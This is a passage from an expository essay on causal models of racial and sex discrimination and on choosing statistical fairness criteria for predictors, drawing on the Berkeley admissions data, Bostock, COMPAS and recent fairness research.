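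The résumé experiments still have value, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann say they don't dispute the moral conclusions drawn from much of this work. When large American companies contacted applicants with distinctively White names more often than those with distinctively Black names, the names caused the gap, whatever they suggested to employers. Calling the gap discrimination requires a further premise, that employers should treat identical résumés identically. Almost everyone accepts this premise for entry-level jobs, which makes it easy to overlook, but people agree less about what prosecutors should do with arrest records.

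Hu and Kohler-Hausmann go further and propose replacing the separate variables for race and record with one variable for the whole racialised record. They reject the usual statistical term for such cases, an "interaction", because it suggests two separate meanings that come together. They compare this to explaining the effect of reading the word "effect" as the effect of reading "e" combined with that of reading "ffect". We can't tell from the data which description is right, because with two races and two kinds of record there are four charging rates to explain, and a model with an interaction can fit all four as exactly as a model with a single combined variable.

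### Race and gender as higher-level descriptions

Some philosophers want to keep treating race as a cause. Marcellesi (2013), in *Is race a cause?*, sketches an argument that one can't explain racial discrimination without assuming that race is a cause. Tolbert, in *Causal Agnosticism About Race*, thinks it reasonable to withhold judgement on whether it is, because of unsolved problems in choosing the variables.

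In *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, Weinberger says that many experiments on racial discrimination manipulate a signal through which race influences the outcome, such as the name on a résumé, and don't need to manipulate race itself. He accepts that whether something counts as a signal for race depends partly on sociological and moral questions, but he thinks ordinary causal tests can still detect discrimination once people have answered those questions.

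This works if names only signal race or gender, but it faces a problem if names are also part of what race or gender is. The same is true of clothes, pronouns, colleges and anything else in the graph. In *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues worry that once Weinberger has reclassified all of these as signals, nothing is left for gender to consist of. In their own 2025 proposal, they accept for the sake of argument that gender is a social construction and try to show that one can still model it as a cause.

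A bird that has learned to peck at red objects pecks at a crimson object because it is red, and also because it is crimson. Both are good causal explanations. But one can't draw an arrow between "red" and "crimson" in the same graph, because nobody can change an object from red to blue without also changing its shade. The solution is to draw one graph with colours and another with shades, and to add a rule that assigns each shade to a colour.

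Gender is modelled in the same way. The lower-level graph contains features such as name, pronouns, clothes and education, and the higher-level graph contains gender. A rule called an alignment maps combinations of these features to genders. Each graph satisfies modularity on its own, since neither contains both gender and its parts. Anyone who disagrees with the model's theory of gender can say what is wrong with the alignment.

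For this to work perfectly, the two graphs have to make the same predictions. Any change of shade from red to blue should have the same effect on the bird, so that it doesn't matter whether the object went from crimson to turquoise or from scarlet to cyan. Mossé and colleagues call this causal consistency. It seems unlikely to hold exactly for gender. Suppose, with invented figures, that three changes to a résumé each make an employer more likely to think that the applicant is a woman:

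| Change to the résumé | Fall in the callback rate |
|---|---|
| "Andrew" becomes "Anne" | 4 points |
| Columbia becomes Barnard, a women's college | 1 point |
| "He/him" becomes "she/her" | 10 points |

The effect of gender could be the ordinary average of these (5 points), the geometric average (about 3.4), or the largest (10). Mossé and colleagues say that this choice depends partly on why discrimination matters. They cite the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw, who argued in 1989 that discrimination law should attend to the experience of Black women in particular. Someone who agrees with her may not want to use an average, because it can hide the worst treatment.

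The two-level model also separates the question of what gender is from the question of who deserves equal treatment. Suppose researchers send a man and a woman to job interviews, both wearing skirts, to find out how employers treat men who don't dress as people expect. In a single graph, holding clothes constant while gender varies implies that clothes aren't part of gender, which is a strange assumption for a study of gendered dress. In the two-level model, the researchers can say that skirts are part of gender and still hold them constant, because they think these two applicants deserve equal treatment. They have to defend that moral view, but it no longer looks like a claim about what gender is.

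Mossé and colleagues respond to the objection that causal models of discrimination are impossible in principle. They say it is still an open question whether any alignment works for gender.

Their answer also preserves only part of the Berkeley calculation. The higher-level graph can't contain any of the parts of gender. If the choice of department is one of those parts, that graph has no path through department, and one can't use it to divide the effect of sex into direct and indirect effects. The lower-level graph could still show what happens when somebody changes the name on an application but not the department. For most purposes that is the part of the direct effect worth knowing, though somebody would still have to judge how well it captures discrimination against women.

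### Jamal and his white counterparts

Hu argues in Phenomenal World's *Disparate Causes, pt. II* (2019) that even if these difficulties were resolved and everyone agreed to treat race as a cause, classifying paths still couldn't do what its users want.

Her example is Jamal, a Black pupil at Pomona High School, where most pupils are Black. He has a grade average of 3.7 and has applied for a job. Part of his average reflects what he knows, and part reflects a school environment that is hostile to Black pupils. Someone who considers the second influence unfair will want to compare Jamal with the white applicant he would have been without it. Hu offers three candidates, all called Greg:

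| Applicant | School | Grade average | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamal | Pomona | 3.70 | |
| Greg | Pomona | 3.70 | None |
| Greg | Pomona | 3.90 | Average gap between Black and white pupils at Pomona |
| Greg | Diamond Ranch, a mostly white school nearby | 3.82 | Average gap between Black and white pupils nationwide |

If the employer calls back everyone with at least 3.8, Jamal gets the same result as the first Greg and a worse one than the other two. With a cut-off of 3.85, he does worse than only one Greg. One could also use the gap for the state or for pupils in Jamal's year. Hu points out that each of these gaps is as factual as the others, so the facts alone are not enough to choose between the Gregs. She also doubts that anybody thinks about racial equality this way.

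The choice is a little less open than the table suggests. We need moral judgement to choose the complaint, but once we have chosen it, some comparisons answer it better than others as a matter of fact. If the complaint is that Pomona treats its Black pupils badly, we need to know what Jamal's grades would have been there without the hostility. The national gap between the two groups' average grades is a poor answer, and even the gap at Pomona is only a rough one, because the groups may differ in ways other than how the school treats them. If the complaint is that Black families can't afford to live near Diamond Ranch, it makes more sense to compare Jamal with a Greg from that school.

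Hu's more serious charge is that the method is circular. People classify the paths, remove the effects they consider unfair and look at the result. If the result matches their sense of fairness, the classification seems right, but only because the same moral views went into it. If the result doesn't match, they will change the classification. Hu asks what the causal reasoning adds. She would rather start by asking what outcomes a racially just procedure should produce. Her example is Stuyvesant, an elite public high school in New York that admitted fewer than ten Black students. She thinks views about the purpose of such schools would settle whether this was unfair, without anyone calculating the effects along each path.

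It is true that the method can't justify the moral views that people put into it. But a household budget also contains nothing that wasn't in the receipts, and people still learn from it that they can't afford the holiday. Consider three opinions about Berkeley:

- A college is responsible only for its own conduct.
- Berkeley distributed its places among the departments fairly.
- The fourteen-point gap shows that Berkeley wronged its female applicants.

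Somebody could easily hold all three opinions. But the path calculation showed, assuming no confounding, that the gap came from where women applied and how many places each department had, rather than from how the committees treated them. If the college isn't responsible for where women applied, and it distributed the places fairly, the gap isn't its fault. The person therefore has to give up one of the opinions, though not necessarily the one about the gap. In this way, causal reasoning can change a moral view rather than just restate it.

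If two people disagree about whether the gap was unfair, the same exercise can help them find out whether their disagreement is about what schoolteachers did, the distribution of places, or what a college owes to people whom others have discouraged. Hu allows for some of this, saying that causal thinking can clarify moral judgements and that drawing a causal diagram might be good for public debate.

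Starting with outcomes can miss unfairness in what caused them. Plečko and Bareinboim describe an imaginary accounting firm that hired men and women at the same rate. Anyone who looked only at outcomes would be satisfied, even if bad working conditions had driven older women out of the profession.

### Where values enter

These arguments don't all support the same conclusion. One could hold that values determine which question researchers ask, that values determine which variables they choose, or that values help determine what causes what.

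Almost everyone accepts that an analyst's values affect which question she asks. Examples are the choice between Jamal's counterparts and the choice between Berkeley's two direct effects, one for the departments women chose and one for the departments men chose. Hu's charge of circularity also supports this claim but nothing stronger, since it concerns what people do with a graph they have already drawn. An analyst who accepts the claim can still work in the usual order, writing down whose complaint she is investigating and then calculating. Someone with different politics who asks the same question of the same data, under the same assumptions, should get the same number.

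A more troubling thought is that analysts choose variables according to their values. Hu illustrates this with two graphs of race and wages in *Direct Effects* (Phenomenal World, 2020). Suppose that Black workers in a city earn $8,000 a year less than white workers. They earn $3,000 less in the same jobs, and the other $5,000 arises because the labour market channels them into worse-paid jobs. One analyst draws a single arrow from race to wages and reports a direct effect of $8,000. Another adds a variable for type of job and reports a direct effect of $3,000. They agree about everything that happens in the labour market, but if discrimination is the direct effect of race, they disagree by $5,000 about how much of it there is. Adding more variables on the path from race to wages can reduce the direct effect further, until none is left.

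The 2024 paper on perception also supports this claim, because a researcher has to decide what belongs to the perception of race and what to hold constant. The abstraction model supports it too, because somebody has to choose the parts of gender and how to combine their effects. But moral views aren't the only reason for choosing variables. Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell divided the Berkeley data by department because departments made the decisions, which was a fact about the university. In Hu's example, both analysts would predict the same rise in pay if somebody moved Black workers into better jobs.

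So "the direct effect of race is $3,000" is an incomplete finding. The analyst should also list the variables between race and wages, give a reason for including each one, and report the figure with and without the disputed variables.

The boldest claim is that moral facts help determine what causes what. Hu defends it for race and sex in *Normative Facts and Causal Structure*, whose abstract on PhilPeople describes the causal order as depending on "the moral and political". Her *Sex Discrimination, Normativity, and Begging the Causal Question* (2025) challenges the popular view that an action is sex discrimination if sex caused the bad outcome in the right way. She argues that attempts to settle whether sex was the cause assume the answer.

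A Supreme Court case from 2020, *Bostock v. Clayton County*, which Mossé and colleagues discuss, shows how this can happen. An employer had fired a man for being gay, and the Court had to decide whether this was discrimination because of sex. Suppose both sides agree on what the employer would have done with four employees:

| | Attracted to men | Attracted to women |
|---|---|---|
| Man | Fires him | Keeps him |
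| Woman | Keeps her | Fires her |

The majority compared the gay man who was fired with a woman who was also attracted to men. The employer would have kept her, so on that comparison the man's sex made the difference. The dissenting judges found that his sex made no difference, because they compared him with a gay woman, whom the employer would also have fired. Both sides changed the man's sex and kept "everything else" the same, but they disagreed about whether that meant keeping his attraction to men or his being gay. A judge who insists on the second comparison has already assumed that a rule against gay people isn't a rule about sex, which is what the Court had to decide.

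This is good evidence for Hu's charge of begging the question, but weaker evidence that morality helps to determine what the causes are. The judges' values affected which two employees they compared and whether they would say that the man lost his job "because of sex", but no moral view would change what the employer would have done with any of the four. Hu could answer that "sex caused the dismissal" is itself a causal claim, and that the table doesn't make it true or false until somebody chooses a comparison. If so, the dispute is partly about whether that sentence is a description of the employer's behaviour or a moral judgement of it.

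Philosophers have a similar dispute about causes in general. If a houseplant dies, people blame the flatmate who had promised to water it, although a neighbour with a key could have saved it just as easily. In experiments, people are more likely to pick out someone who broke a rule as the cause. Some philosophers infer that causation itself depends on rules and norms, but McDonald, in *Norms in Actual Causation*, argues that the evidence fits a value-free account better. Statham (2018), in *Normative commitments, causal structure, and policy disagreement*, looks beyond single events to arguments about alternative energy, where she thinks people's moral commitments influence their causal claims more widely. The dispute is unsettled, and a theory based on cases like the houseplant may not apply to sex and race.

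If Hu is right, two analysts who both read the data correctly could still draw different arrows from "sex" because their moral views differ. They couldn't agree on the graph before discussing the ethics, and their readers would need to know the moral premises behind the arrows as well as the statistical ones. The analysts could still agree on a good deal if they described changes that somebody could actually make, such as putting a different name on an application, before calling the result an effect of sex. In the dismissal case, they could publish all four cells of the table and then argue about which two to compare.

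## Choosing a statistical fairness criterion for a predictor

A university that has classified its causal paths may also want a model that predicts its admission decisions, perhaps to sort thousands of applications quickly. If it trains the model on past decisions, it needs a way to check whether the predictions are fair. The usual tests are statistical criteria, which require only the records and the predictions. Zanna and colleagues see this as a strength, because such criteria can measure a disparity without a complete account of how it arose. They add that each criterion still encodes a choice about what should be equal.

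### Three criteria and why they conflict

Write *A* for the applicant's sex, *Y* for the recorded decision and *Ŷ* for the prediction, with 1 meaning admission and 0 rejection. The three best-known criteria are:

- Demographic parity: P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *A* = 0) = P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *A* = 1). The model predicts admission equally often for men and women.
- Equal error rates: P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = 0, *A* = 0) = P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = 0, *A* = 1), and P(*Ŷ* = 0 | *Y* = 1, *A* = 0) = P(*Ŷ* = 0 | *Y* = 1, *A* = 1). False positives are equally common among the rejected of each sex, and false negatives among the admitted.
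- Calibration: P(*Y* = 1 | *Ŷ*, *A* = 0) = P(*Y* = 1 | *Ŷ*, *A* = 1). A given prediction means the same chance of admission for a man as for a woman.

An invented college admitted 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women. Its model makes these predictions:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted | 50 | 30 |
| Admitted, and the model predicted it | 40 | 24 |
| Rejected, but the model predicted admission | 10 | 14 |
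| All predicted admissions | 50 | 38 |
| Share of predicted admissions that were correct | 80% | 63% |

The model has equal error rates because, for both men and women, it correctly predicts admission for 80% of admitted applicants and wrongly predicts it for 20% of rejected ones. It fails demographic parity because it predicts admission for 50 men and 38 women. It also fails calibration because its predictions of admission are correct 80% of the time for men and 63% of the time for women.

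Better programming would not remove this conflict. Let *p* be a group's base rate, the share of its members who have the outcome. Let *t* be the share of admitted applicants whom the model recognises and *f* the share of rejected ones whom it wrongly predicts to get in. The share of predicted admissions that are correct is

*tp* / (*tp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

If *t* and *f* are the same for both groups, this share is larger for the group with the higher base rate, unless *f* or *t* is zero. A similar calculation for predicted rejections shows that equal error rates and calibration can hold together only if the base rates are equal or the model makes no mistakes. (A model that is always wrong also qualifies.)

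When base rates differ, demographic parity conflicts with both equal error rates and calibration. A group's share of predicted admissions is *f* + (*t* − *f*)*p*, where *t* is the true positive rate, *f* the false positive rate and *p* the base rate. If *t* and *f* are the same across groups but *p* differs, the shares are equal only when *t* = *f*, and the prediction then carries no information about the outcome. If calibration and demographic parity both hold, the base rates must be equal. So when base rates differ, a useful model that makes some mistakes can meet at most one of the three criteria.

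### From paths to a criterion

Chiappa and Isaac propose choosing by how one has classified the causal paths from the sensitive attribute to the recorded outcome:

| Causal paths | What to require of the prediction |
|---|---|
| All unfair | Demographic parity |
| All fair | Equal error rates or calibration |
| Some fair, some unfair | Removal of the unfair influence only |

If every causal path from sex to the outcome is unfair, any influence of sex on the predictions is unfair, so the predictions should be independent of sex. If every path is fair, the predictions may reflect the difference between men and women, but how often the model is right should not depend on sex. This rule leaves open whether to require equal error rates or calibration. The choice depends partly on who bears the mistakes. An applicant whom the model wrongly marks down will care about false negatives, while an admissions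 officer who reads the predictions needs them to mean the same thing for everyone.

If even one causal path is unfair, equal error rates and calibration are the wrong tests. Suppose a biased college admits 50% of men and 30% of women, and a model predicts every decision correctly. The model makes no mistakes in either group, so it passes both tests, but it also reproduces the 20-point gap.

An imperfect model can have the same fault. Under equal error rates, the gap in predictions is the gap in outcomes multiplied by *t* − *f*. In the table above, that is 20 × 0.6 = 12 points. Ashurst, Carey and colleagues (2022), in *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions*, prove that for yes-or-no outcomes, equal error rates prevent a model from enlarging the gap. They also prove that calibration prevents yes-or-no predictions from shrinking it, even when the gap is unfair.

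Demographic parity also gives the wrong result when some causal paths are fair and others are unfair. Suppose 8 points of the 20-point gap come from biased committees and 12 from a choice of department that everyone accepts as fair. A fair model would predict a gap of 12 points. Demographic parity requires a gap of zero, and the other two criteria would allow a gap of 20.

The recorded outcome may itself be the unfair decision. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (Oneto and Chiappa, 2020) gives an example in which police search white drivers when the chance of finding contraband exceeds 30%, but minority drivers when it exceeds 10%. Economists and lawyers look for such double standards with the "outcome test", which compares how often searches of each group find something. Calibration resembles this test, but if the training data record whom the police searched rather than who had contraband,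 it only checks that the model predicts searches equally well for both groups, so a model that copied the double standard perfectly would pass.

### When unfair effects cancel

Demographic parity is a reasonable requirement when every path is unfair, but meeting it doesn't prove that a model is fair. Take a college with two departments, where schools have pushed women towards the easier one and the committees mark women down in both:

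| | Easier department | Harder department | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of men applying | 50% | 50% | |
| Share of women applying | 75% | 25% | |
| Men admitted | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| Women admitted | 50% | 10% | 40% |

The committees' bias lowers women's overall admission rate by 10 points. Women's choice of department raises it by 10 points, since 50% of women would be admitted if each department accepted them at the rate it accepts men. The two effects cancel, so a model that reproduced these decisions exactly would satisfy demographic parity, even though women's chance of admission is 10 points lower than men's in each department.

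In *Causal Fairness Analysis*, Plečko and Bareinboim prove that training a model until the overall gap disappears almost never removes the effects along the separate paths.

Oneto and Chiappa describe a stricter version of demographic parity that requires a model's scores to have the same distribution in both groups, so that parity holds at every cut-off. The college above would fail this test. If the model gave each applicant's chance of admission as a score, a cut-off of 55% would accept half of the men and none of the women. But a model could pass even the stricter test by ranking men carefully and giving women scores at random from the same distribution, so that the best-qualified women would be no more likely to score highly than the least qualified.

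### Removing only the unfair influence

When some causal paths are fair and others are unfair, Chiappa and Isaac recommend path-specific counterfactual fairness. The model predicts what would happen to an applicant if their sex were different along the unfair paths and unchanged along the fair ones.

The earlier scoring formula can show how this works:

score = 10 + 0.8 × marks + 2 × ease of entering the department − 5 if the applicant is a woman + anything else in the file

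A new applicant has marks of 65 and has applied to a department with an ease of 3. The college hasn't decided on her application yet, so the analyst can't use its decision to work out what else her file might be worth. An ordinary model predicts 10 + 52 + 6 − 5 = 63. The fair model makes the same corrections as in the earlier example of a rejected applicant. Removing the 5-point penalty on the direct path gives 68. If the path through department is unfair too, adding back the 3 points she lost on it gives 71. When the equations aren't linear, the correction for her choice of department may not be a single number, so the analyst draws many plausible values and averages the resulting predictions.

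The model needs the applicant's sex as an input to make these corrections. It has to estimate the effect of sex from past decisions before it can remove that effect, so deleting the sex column from the data would not achieve the same result.

For Berkeley, suppose there was no confounding, the direct path is unfair and the path through department is fair. The corrected model would predict, for each applicant, the men's admission rate in the department they chose. Across the six departments, its average prediction would be 44.5% for men and 30.25% for women. The model fails demographic parity by more than 14 percentage points. Under these assumptions it should, because the whole difference comes from where people applied. If the path through department is also unfair, the model would correct for women's choice of department too, and the average prediction would be 44.5% for both sexes.

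Someone also has to choose which group's treatment counts as normal. If the model instead predicted the women's rate in each department, the gap would grow from 14 points to 21. In the linear formula, this choice would only shift everyone's score by 5 points.

### When ignoring sex makes a predictor unfair

A model can be unfair even if the recorded outcome is perfectly fair. In an example from Chiappa and Isaac, music students take a test at the start of their degree and another at the end. Both tests measure aptitude, but the examiners of the first test mark women down. The final test is unbiased. The graph is

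sex → first test ← aptitude → final test

There is no causal path from sex to the final test, and men and women do equally well on it. But a university that predicts final results from first-test results will bring the examiners' bias into its predictions.

Let *A* be −1 for women and +1 for men, let *M* be aptitude, measured so that it averages zero, and set every coefficient to 1. Then

first test = *A* + *M*

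final test = *M*

A model that sees only the first test can't tell how much of a score is aptitude and how much is bias. In this example the two vary by equal amounts, so the best linear prediction is half of the first score, (*A* + *M*)/2. A model that also sees sex can subtract the bias, and its best prediction is the first score minus *A*, which is exactly *M*. For a woman and a man who both have an aptitude of 1, the results are:

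| | Woman | Man |
|---|---|---|
| First test | 0 | 2 |
| Final test | 1 | 1 |
| Prediction without sex | 0 | 1 |
| Prediction with sex | 1 | 1 |

The model that ignores sex predicts a worse result for the woman, although she will do as well as the man. The model that uses sex is fairer and more accurate. This counts against "fairness through unawareness", the idea that a model is fair if it doesn't use the sensitive attribute. The usual objection is that other variables, such as neighbourhood, can stand in for race. The music test raises a different objection, that a model can't interpret a student's score without using the student's sex.

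Ashurst and colleagues call this introduced unfairness. They show that including the sensitive attribute as an input removes any incentive to introduce a gap, provided training rewards the model for predicting the expected outcome, as a squared-error loss does.

Training that rewards only correct yes-or-no answers can produce a large gap between groups even when the real gap is small. In one hiring example, 80% of men and 20% of women have degrees in mathematics, and the rest have degrees in statistics. Mathematics graduates pass a test 51% of the time and statistics graduates 49%, so the pass rates of men and women differ by only 1.2 percentage points. A model that must answer yes or no gets the most answers right by predicting that every mathematics graduate will pass and every statistics graduate will fail, which widens the gap between men and women to 60 points.

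The better model in the music example corrects scores according to sex. Title VII would stop an American employer from doing the same with the scores of a biased employment test.

### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS is the best-known case in which two sides relied on different fairness criteria. Broward County, Florida, used the tool to assess defendants before trial. It scored each of them from 1 to 10, with 1 to 4 meaning low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. The exact method is proprietary, but Chiappa and Isaac cite public reports that it combines a 137-point assessment with facts such as age and the number of prior arrests.

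In 2016 journalists at ProPublica compared the scores with what the defendants went on to do. Chiappa and Isaac give these figures:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded as reoffending | 52% | 39% |
| Labelled medium or high risk | 58% | 33% |
| Labelled medium or high risk, among those who did not reoffend | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Labelled low risk, among those who did reoffend | 28.0% | 47.7% |

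ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased. Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to have received a medium or high score, and white defendants who reoffended were much more likely than Black ones to have received a low score.

The developer, Equivant (formerly Northpointe), replied that the scores were calibrated, meaning that at the important cut-offs, defendants with the same label reoffended at similar rates whatever their race. Later analyses supported this, though the match was approximate. The table implies that about 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants with a medium or high label reoffended.

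Both sides' figures were correct, which was possible because the two groups had different base rates. Suppose a tool had false positive and false negative rates of 30% for both groups. With base rates of 52% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, a medium or high label would have meant a 72% chance of reoffending for a Black defendant and a 60% chance for a white one, so the tool would not have been calibrated. Many people concluded that a court has to choose which kind of unfairness it prefers.

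Chiappa and Isaac think both sides used the wrong test. Because the police concentrate on certain neighbourhoods, race can affect both how many prior arrests a defendant has and whether the police record a new offence. If either influence is unfair, neither equal error rates nor calibration is suitable, and Chiappa and Isaac call the incompatibility between the two criteria "irrelevant".

Their argument assumes that arrests are a distorted measure of offending. Suppose half of the defendants in each group commit another crime, and the police catch 60% of the Black offenders and 40% of the white ones. The recorded reoffending rates are then 30% and 20%. A model that predicted these records perfectly would pass both tests, but it would label Black defendants as reoffenders 1.5 times as often as white defendants, even though both groups reoffended at the same rate. Some people recorded as not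 reoffending did reoffend but were never caught, so a "false positive" may be someone the model was right about.

The argument against the two criteria holds even if the distortion is small, since one unfair path is enough. Choosing a replacement depends on how much each path contributes and whether it is fair. Demographic parity would fit if policing explained the whole thirteen-point difference in base rates, or if every other cause of it was also unfair. If policing explained five points and the rest reflected real differences in offending, one would also have to decide whether influence along those other paths was fair. We can't tell from arrest records how much of the difference each cause explains, though surveys of crime victims might help.

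### A test for each path

In *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, Plečko and Bareinboim treat demographic parity and calibration as two ends of a spectrum. Their method leads to demographic parity if no causal path may carry influence, and to calibration if every path may. Between these extremes, they test each path separately. At the college where 8 points of the gap come from biased committees and 12 from a fair choice of department, the predictions should show an effect of 0 points along the direct path and 12 through department. A model with an effect of 18 points through department would exaggerate a legitimate difference.

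They tried this on COMPAS by imagining a court that allowed differences due to age and sex but not those due to race, whether direct or through a defendant's juvenile record, prior offences and current charge. The table gives the effect of being non-white rather than white, in percentage points:

| | Recorded reoffending | COMPAS prediction | Their corrected prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | −0.1 | +6.0 | −0.7 |
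| Through criminal record and charge | +5.1 | +7.7 | +0.3 |
| Differences in age and sex | +3.2 | +3.8 | +2.8 |

The COMPAS predictions fail on the first two rows, where the effect should be zero. They pass on the third, where the difference between 3.8 and 3.2 could easily be chance. The corrected predictions pass on all three rows. They are also closer to demographic parity and less well calibrated than the COMPAS predictions.

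Plečko and Bareinboim call the imaginary court's classification arbitrary. A real court that permitted the use of prior offences would want the effect in the second row to match the 5.1 points in the records. Chiappa and Isaac's point about policing would then apply to the 5.1 points, so the fairness of copying the recorded effect along a permitted path would depend on how accurate the records are.

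The results also depend on the causal graph. Rho and colleagues used a graph with no causal path from race to the score, so they counted the entire racial gap in COMPAS scores as spurious.

Researchers were still using the COMPAS data and disagreeing about prior offences in 2026. *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning* (Edström, Barros and colleagues, 2026) treats prior offences as a legitimate basis for prediction, and its method protects defendants against the direct influence of race and age. Someone who accepts the argument about policing would reject this use of prior offences, however well the method works.

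### When the gap comes from who is in the data

Groups can also differ in a dataset because of how people got into it. In *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, Anthis and Veitch (2023) identify which statistical criterion is equivalent to counterfactual fairness in each of three situations. Counterfactual fairness requires that a prediction would stay the same if the person's sensitive attribute were different, with no exceptions for fair paths.

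In the first case, the records are wrong. Race affects whether a crime is reported and prosecuted, but not whether someone commits one. Counterfactual fairness is then equivalent to demographic parity. This agrees with Chiappa and Isaac's rule, since the only path from race to the recorded outcome is unfair.

In the second situation, the outcome affects who appears in the data. Suppose a disease is equally common among rich and poor people, but a hospital has test results mainly for rich people who come for routine checks and poor people who already feel ill. A blood marker shows up in 80% of the sick and 10% of the healthy, regardless of wealth.

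| | Rich | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the data | 1,000 | 200 |
| Sick | 100 | 100 |
| Marker present | 170 (17%) | 90 (45%) |
| Share of those with the marker who are sick | 47% | 89% |

A model that uses only the marker treats rich and poor patients alike. It has equal error rates but fails demographic parity and calibration, because the poor patients in the data are more often ill. Equal error rates are the right test here, since a model that satisfied demographic parity would have to miss illness in some poor patients or wrongly predict it in some rich ones.

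In the third situation, the information used for prediction affects who appears in the data. A bank may have records mostly for customers with good finances, especially in one group. If repayment depends only on those finances, a model that uses only them will be calibrated, even though approval rates differ between the groups. Calibration is then equivalent to counterfactual fairness.

Anthis and Veitch also question the common belief that fairness reduces accuracy. They added an artificial sensitive attribute and artificial errors to the UCI Adult income data. On the records biased by these errors, the fair model was right 77% of the time and an ordinary model 83%. On the data without the added errors, the fair model did better, 82% to 80%. An institution that checks a fair model against biased records will therefore underestimate the model's accuracy.

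These equivalences hold only under strong assumptions. Effects must not cancel exactly, which excludes the college with two departments. The sensitive attribute also can't have a real effect on what the model is meant to predict, which excludes cases like Berkeley, where sex influenced admission through a choice that may have been fair.

### Newer methods

Recent work reduces how much an analyst must know about the causal model. The original version of counterfactual fairness requires detailed knowledge of it. *FairPFN* (2025) notes that Plečko and Bareinboim's framework requires much less, because the analyst only has to sort the variables into groups such as confounders and mediators. *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* (2026) goes further and works with a causal graph that is only partly known. Its method draws arrows between clusters of variables instead of individual variables, which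 takes far fewer statistical tests.

Edström and colleagues extend the path-by-path test to attributes such as age, which has too many values to compare in pairs. They measure how the prediction changes when age changes by a tiny amount along each path. They also show that sometimes no predictor meets every requirement. Paths can share arrows, and if every arrow on a forbidden path also belongs to a permitted one, blocking the forbidden path will disrupt a permitted one. In that case, their algorithm searches for a compromise.

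Leininger and colleagues avoid the conflict between criteria by adjusting the data before training. They imagine a world in which the sensitive attribute has no effect on the outcome, so the base rates are equal and all three criteria can hold at once. Their adjusted data came close to this in simulations and with American mortgage records. They assume that the whole difference between the groups should be removed or, in the terms of Chiappa and Isaac's rule, that every path is unfair.

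None of these methods classifies the causal paths as fair or unfair. *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026) says path-specific fairness leaves that decision to institutions, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) warns that experts may not even agree on the causal graph.

### Can causal fairness make everyone worse off?

Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) argue in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* that causal criteria can defeat the purposes of the people who adopt them. They imagine a college with 100,000 applicants. Race affects educational opportunities, which affect applicants' preparation and their scores on an admissions test. The committee sees only race and test scores. It wants to admit students who will graduate and to have a diverse class.

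Nilforoshan and colleagues calculated the best admissions policy that satisfied each of several causal definitions of fairness. In every case, another policy would have produced more graduates and more students from the disadvantaged group. The policies that met the fairness definitions were Pareto dominated, so everyone who cares about graduation and diversity, however they weigh the two, would prefer an alternative. The researchers prove that this happens for almost every possible population, under fairly mild conditions.

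In the example, a lottery that gives every applicant the same chance is the only policy that satisfies counterfactual fairness. It is also the only policy that satisfies a path-specific version of the criterion, which forbids race from influencing decisions through opportunities and test scores.

To see why, suppose the highest chance of admission for any applicant is 80%. If the applicants with that chance had been of the other race, some would have scored high and others low, so their chance would have been an average over applicants of that race with many different scores. Fairness requires this average to be 80% too. Since nobody's chance is above 80%, all of those applicants must have a chance of exactly 80%, whatever their scores. The same reasoning in reverse shows that everyone of the first race must also have an 80% chance. The college can then lower this shared chance to match its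 number of places. If the committee also knew the applicants' ages, and race had no connection with age, it could admit people by age but still not by test score.

A college that writes a causal definition of fairness into its admissions algorithm to protect disadvantaged applicants could admit fewer of them, and fewer who go on to graduate.

However, whether the definition requires a lottery depends on how race affects scores. If being of a different race would have changed every applicant's score by the same amount, say 5 points, the college could satisfy the definition by setting the cut-off 5 points lower for the disadvantaged group. Chiappa and Isaac's linear method makes this kind of correction. Nilforoshan and colleagues acknowledge this exception but expect it to be rare, because race probably affects different people's scores in different ways. This seems right, so the simple corrections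 in textbook examples may not work for real applicants.

A defender of causal fairness could also object that the theorem considers only people who judge a policy by its results and agree on how to rank applicants of the same race. Others may believe that a biased test wrongs an applicant and that the college owes her a correction, even if somewhat fewer students graduate as a result. Most constraints on how to treat people make some outcomes worse. A rule against convicting defendants without evidence presumably lets some criminals go, but people don't usually consider this a good reason to abandon it. The objection is stronger when the constraint makes outcomes modestly worse than when it leads to a lottery, which ignores applicants' scores rather than correcting them.

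In *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, Plečko and Bareinboim (2024) cite the theorem and agree that fairness and usefulness are almost always in tension. They propose measuring the tension separately for each path, by comparing the reduction in the gap between groups with the model's loss of accuracy when that path's effect is removed. A university might learn that removing the direct effect of sex barely reduces accuracy, while removing the effect through department reduces it a great deal. It could then remove the direct effect immediately and debate what to do about the effect through department.

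Anthis and Veitch's finding that a fair model can be more accurate on unbiased data is also a partial answer. It applies when the records are distorted, as arrest records may be. It helps less with the imaginary college, which records graduation correctly.

The alternatives may also be illegal, because the policies that do best in the theorem set a separate cut-off for each race, and since 2023 American universities may not give applicants an advantage because of their race. Nilforoshan and colleagues prove a similar result for equal error rates, so the difficulty also affects some non-causal definitions of fairness.

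The researchers would rather have institutions choose the policy with the best expected consequences and count diversity among those consequences. This still takes causal reasoning, because the college has to predict what would happen to each applicant if it admitted or rejected them. It also takes a moral judgement about how many graduates a more diverse class is worth, and the researchers recognise that finding out what people prefer is hard. In their example, they treated admitting a student from the disadvantaged group as worth a quarter of a degree, a figure that admissions records could not show to be right or wrong.
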